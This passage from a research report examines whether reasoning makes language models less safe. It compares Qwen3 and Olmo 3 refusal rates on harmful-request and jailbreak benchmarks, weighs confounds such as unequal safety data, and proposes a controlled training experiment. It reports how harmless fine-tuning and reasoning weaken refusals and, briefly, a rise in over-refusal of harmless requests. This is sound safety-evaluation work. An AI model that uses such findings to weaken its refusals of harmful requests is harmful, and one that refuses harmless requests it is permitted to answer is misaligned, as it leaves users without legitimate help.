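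The change in the gap is a better baseline for such pairs, because the shared part cancels there too. The jailbreak gap barely changed in the Qwen3 update, which gives little reason to distrust it, but the plain-prompt gap changed by more than its original size and remains in doubt. The update shift is still the right baseline for comparing an old chat model with a new reasoning model.

However, if a developer always gives its chat models more safety data than its reasoning models, the gap between them will also persist from release to release and look like an effect of reasoning.

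A model can become much safer with each release and still be less safe when it reasons, so a large change from updates doesn't show that reasoning has no effect. It does make a gap between a reasoning model and a chat model weak evidence about reasoning, whose effect could be large, small or zero.

Chat updates may also contain reasoning training, as V3-0324's did when DeepSeek borrowed methods from R1. If such training makes models less safe, the chat model becomes less safe too, and the gap shrinks even though reasoning is as harmful as before. The chat model's update shift, used as the baseline, would then include some of the reasoning effect it is meant to exclude. Chat training can greatly improve reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues report that the accuracy of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter Instruct model on AIME 2025 rose from 8.2% to 57.9% between imitation and the end of reinforcement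 learning. Testers can partly account for this by recording how long each chat model's answers are and how often it works through a problem before answering.

Finally, an update may add safety training to only one mode. The gap between modes would then change because of the new safety data, and testing all four combinations of model type and date wouldn't reveal this. Researchers would need to inspect the training data or run a test in which they control it.

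### Designs that hold more constant

| Design | What stays fixed | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching reasoning on and off | All the weights | Effect of writing out reasoning | Effect of having trained the model to reason |
| Testing both kinds of model before and after an update | The test and the developer | Both gaps and both update shifts | Which training data caused a change |
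| Testing public checkpoints after each training stage | The base model, with known data | Shift from each stage | Effects of differences between the two sets of data |
| Adding reasoning examples to a chat model | The starting weights | Effect of those examples | Whether other examples would do the same |

### Switching reasoning on and off

The most careful test with fixed weights is by Latif and colleagues, who ran four Qwen3 hybrid models in reasoning and chat modes on 1,636 harmful requests, 1,200 from AILuminate and 436 from SORRY-Bench. SORRY-Bench covers 44 categories of request that a model should refuse. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the final answers and the written reasoning separately.

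The next table gives the gap between reasoning on and reasoning off in percentage points. The first two columns of gaps are from Latif and colleagues' paired comparisons, with 95% intervals for final answers. The last two are this report's own calculations from the rates they report for two other judges, Llama Guard 2 on AILuminate and SORRY-Bench's own judge on SORRY-Bench.

| Model | Final answer | Answer or reasoning | Llama Guard 2 | SORRY-Bench judge |
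|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +6.2 (3.9 to 8.4) | +10.0 | +13.2 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +9.2 (7.1 to 11.4) | +13.4 | +12.5 | +22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.2 (1.5 to 4.9) | +6.5 | +5.8 | +21.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.7 (0.1 to 3.4) | +5.2 | +5.5 | +21.5 |

All 16 gaps are positive, so their direction doesn't depend on the judge, but their size does. For the 8B model, the gap is 1.7 points with one judge and 21.5 with another. Part of that difference comes from the prompts, because SORRY-Bench's judge graded only SORRY-Bench requests. The judges also have different thresholds for calling an answer harmful.

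Latif and colleagues used McNemar's test, a paired analysis that checks whether changes in outcome between the two modes are equally common in each direction. The p-value was below 0.001 for the three smaller models and 0.0535 for the 8B model, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The interval for the 8B model still just excludes zero because it comes from a different method.

The published figures for the 8B model imply that about 196 of 1,626 prompts, or one in eight, changed outcome when reasoning was switched on. Roughly 112 changed in one direction and 84 in the other, so most of the changes cancelled out (own arithmetic). Reasoning may not have caused all of them, because this model's verdicts also changed when Larsen repeated the same requests, and Latif and colleagues collected only one response per prompt in each mode. They also ran the 4B and 8B models with weights compressed to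 4 bits, so the full-precision models might have different gaps between modes.

While evaluating Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tested two Qwen3 hybrids with reasoning on and off. Their safety score averages six tests and gives credit both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. Turning reasoning on lowered the score from 78.4 to 68.3 for the 8B model and from 81.6 to 69.0 for the 32B model. For the 8B model, reasoning seems to have mattered much more under attack than on HarmBench. Its HarmBench result was almost the same in both modes (74.2% and 74.0% safe), but its refusal rate on one family of well-known jailbreak prompts fell from 81.2% to 53.1% with reasoning on.

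The same tables include Qwen3-VL, a family of Qwen models that accept images and come as separate chat and reasoning models. The reasoning model scored 5.2 points higher than the chat model at 8B and 3.1 points lower at 32B (own arithmetic). The hybrids' gaps at the same sizes were far less favourable to reasoning, at −10.1 and −12.6 points. Reasoning doesn't seem to lower safety by a fixed amount within Alibaba's models, though the VL models may also differ from the hybrids in their base model.

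Switching reasoning on and off in one model keeps the weights fixed, so differently trained weights can't explain a gap between the two modes. But this comparison doesn't measure how training a model to reason affects its safety. If that training weakened refusals equally in both modes, the gap would be zero even though the model had become less safe. A gap could also appear without reasoning training having made the model less safe, if safety training covered direct answers better than reasoned ones, as may have happened with the April Qwen3 models.

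### Olmo 3 at each stage of training

The Allen Institute for AI published Olmo 3 checkpoints from each stage of post-training. Latif and colleagues tested the 7B checkpoints with the same requests and judge. The table gives the share of unsafe final answers. The gaps, in percentage points, were calculated for this report, except those in the last row, which come from the paired comparison.

| After this stage | AILuminate: Instruct | Think | Gap | SORRY-Bench: Instruct | Think | Gap |
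|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.8% | 13.8% | +9.0 | 3.0% | 8.9% | +5.9 |
| Preference training | 8.9% | 18.2% | +9.3 | 5.3% | 12.2% | +6.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 9.8% | 15.3% | +5.6 | 3.9% | 7.6% | +3.7 |

The reasoning model was less safe at every stage. Preference training made both models less safe. Reinforcement learning then reduced the gap on both tests, mainly by improving the reasoning model.

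The final gap on AILuminate has a p-value below 0.001 in the paired test. This is evidence that these two checkpoints would also differ on other requests of the same kind, but it doesn't show whether two chat models with different training could differ as much. If the four shifts between stages (two for each model) serve as the baseline, the final AILuminate gap is larger than all of them, and the p-value is 1 in 5. The final SORRY-Bench gap is smaller than the reasoning model's 4.6-point fall during reinforcement learning, so its p-value is 2 in 5 (own arithmetic). Testing more prompts would shrink the p-value from the paired test, but shrinking the p-values based on shifts between stages would take more training runs.

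The Olmo gap may instead reflect more and better safety training for the chat model, and the stage-by-stage results cannot rule this out. Ettinger and colleagues list about 90,000 safety examples in the Think model's imitation data and 110,000 in the Instruct model's. Because the Instruct model started from the Think model's weights, it had learned from both sets, or about 200,000 examples. Its preference data contained about 27,000 safety prompts, compared with 12,000 for Think (own arithmetic from the published counts). DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the responses in the Think model's imitation data for safety, so the Think model learned to refuse from a model whose own refusals were weak.

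Latif and colleagues' results for another set of Olmo models show that the choice of training tasks matters a lot. The Allen Institute trained five "RL-Zero" models from the same 7B base by reinforcement learning alone, each on a different mix of tasks. On SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests. The rate was 10.3% after training on precise instruction following, 35.1% after mathematics and 55.7% after general chat. The range is 45.4 points (own arithmetic), about 12 times the final gap between Think and Instruct. General chat may have led to the highest rate because a judge model rewarded the quality of each answer, and a judge that isn't instructed to consider safety rarely scores a refusal highly.

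### Olmo 3.1 has a documented update for only one kind of model

Ettinger and colleagues also give their own safety scores at each stage, each averaged over three runs. Higher scores are safer, so a negative gap means the reasoning model was less safe. The gaps were calculated for this report.

| After this stage | 7B Instruct | 7B Think | Gap | 32B Instruct | 32B Think | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
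| Imitation | 89.5 | 65.8 | −23.7 | 92.1 | 64.8 | −27.3 |
| Preference training | 89.9 | 67.7 | −22.2 | 88.9 | 65.3 | −23.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 | 87.6 | 70.7 | −16.9 | No model | 68.8 | |
| Reinforcement learning, Olmo 3.1 | No model | No model | | 89.5 | 83.6 | −5.9 |

Olmo 3.1 Think is a post-training update in the strict sense, because the Allen Institute resumed the 32B Think model's reinforcement learning run after 750 steps and continued it to 2,300 on the same data. The safety score rose by 14.8 points (own arithmetic). Unlike R1 on CAISI's jailbreak test, the model started far enough from the limit of the scale for a large change to show.

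The comparison is missing one of its four scores because the report has no 32B Instruct model from before 3.1. The other three show how much the update changed the reasoning model's score and the gap between the two 3.1 models, but not the earlier gap or the change in the chat model's score. Comparing the first Think model with the 3.1 Instruct model gives a gap of −20.7 points, most of which disappears when both models are from 3.1 (own arithmetic).

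On one of the six tests, WildJailbreak, the update reversed the comparison between the Instruct and Think models. The 3.1 Instruct model refused 60.5% of the test's 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts, the first Think model refused 25.6%, and the 3.1 Think model refused 71.7%. The update raised the Think model's refusal rate by 46.1 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points (own arithmetic). A researcher comparing the Instruct model with a Think model would therefore conclude that reasoning makes Olmo much easier to attack if they used the first Think model, and harder to attack if they used the updated one.

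The rise in safety seems to have been unintended. The reinforcement learning data cover mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. Some of the chat prompts came from Tülu 3, an earlier Allen Institute collection that includes safety prompts, so a few harmful requests may have slipped in. Ettinger and colleagues describe most benchmarks outside mathematics, reasoning and instruction following as largely unchanged, and don't discuss the rise in safety. The model also refused more harmless requests, with its refusal rate on those in WildJailbreak rising from 0.3% to 7.7% (own arithmetic).

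The extra training also improved the model's reasoning, raising its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 72.5% to 78.1%. So more reasoning training doesn't always make a model less safe.

### Adding harmless reasoning examples to a chat model

Training on harmless reasoning data can make a chat model less safe. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on 10,000 harmless worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning. On 300 harmful requests, the harmful-response rate rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.3% to 25.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. Each rise has a margin of error of about 6 points (own arithmetic).

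The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones after the training. A simple classifier that read the 3B model's internal activity separated the two with 98% accuracy, but a similar classifier could no longer predict whether the model would refuse. Yan and colleagues similarly found that the original Qwen3-4B recognized harm equally well in both modes. The problem seems to be a weaker link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it.

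The effect did not appear in every model or with every training set. Zhu and colleagues counted a case only if safety got worse while reasoning ability held steady or improved. Qwen2.5-14B didn't meet this criterion in either of two runs, and neither did Google's Gemma 3 4B or Mistral's Ministral 3 3B. Qwen2.5-3B also didn't meet it when trained on a different set of mathematics solutions. Some of these cases failed because reasoning got worse, so they don't show how better training would have affected safety.

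Zhu and colleagues also did not train a second set of models on the same problems with the reasoning removed. They would have needed this control to show that reasoning was responsible, because earlier work cited by Latif and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's refusals without any focus on reasoning.

An experiment in the other direction shows that a little training can move a score by as much as a reasoning gap. Latif and colleagues started from VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-3B. On 200 harmful requests with eight responses each, Qwen2.5-3B gave unsafe responses 10.5% of the time and VibeThinker 15.4%, a gap of 4.9 points (own arithmetic). They then trained VibeThinker for safety with only 30 requests, half of them harmless. Its unsafe rate fell 5.5 points to 9.9%, which closed the gap, while the model kept reasoning and its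 accuracy on a mathematics test barely changed (93.0% before and 92.5% after). The same judge model graded both the training and the test, so the improvement may be overstated.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment is to train matched chat and reasoning models several times, with a different post-training recipe each time. Olmo 3's 7B base is a good starting point because its weights and post-training data are public.

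Researchers would write six training recipes that differ in the ways real updates do, such as the amount of safety data, the model that wrote the refusals and the mix of other tasks. They would use each recipe to train two models from the base weights. Both models would be trained on the same requests and final answers, but only one model's examples would include written reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues already removed the reasoning from some science examples to make training data for Instruct, so preparing both versions of the examples is practical.

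Each recipe then gives one gap between a reasoning model and a chat model trained on the same safety data. If reasoning made no difference, each gap would be as likely to be positive as negative, and all six would have the same sign only 3.1% of the time. With five recipes the figure would be 6.3%, so six is the minimum (own arithmetic). The differences among the six chat models would also give the baseline, which is how much recipe changes alone can move a score.

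Training every model three times with different random seeds, for a total of 36 models, would show how much runs of the same recipe differ. Six hybrids, each trained on both kinds of example, would show whether any harm comes from writing out the reasoning or from having learned to do so.

All the models should get the same plain prompts, jailbreak prompts and harmless requests, with several responses to each. With 1,636 prompts, Latif and colleagues' paired comparisons had margins of error of about 2 points, which is precise enough to detect a 5-point gap. The judge should see only the final answers, so that it can't tell which models reasoned, and people should check a sample of its verdicts.

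The possible results would mean different things:

- If the reasoning model is less safe under all six recipes by a similar amount, reasoning lowers safety in this base model, whatever the recipe.
- If the gap is large under some recipes and absent or reversed under others, its size depends on choices that developers can change.
- If the gaps are close to zero throughout, unequal safety training becomes the likeliest explanation for the gap in the released Olmo models.

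Outside researchers can do imitation and preference training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes carrying out both stages with Olmo 3's recipe, using 2.1 million examples and 150,000 preference pairs, but leaves reinforcement learning for later work. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. The Allen Institute's run for the 7B Think model took about 15 days at first and 6 days with better software.

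Leaving out reinforcement learning would be a mistake, because it produced the largest documented shift in the Olmo line. A reasonable compromise would be to add it only for the two recipes whose results differ most. Three seeds per recipe would mean six reasoning models, plus the matching chat models. Training the reasoning models one after another would take about 36 days at the faster speed (own arithmetic). The chat models would need a strict limit on answer length during this stage, or they might learn to reason in their answers and stop being a useful comparison.
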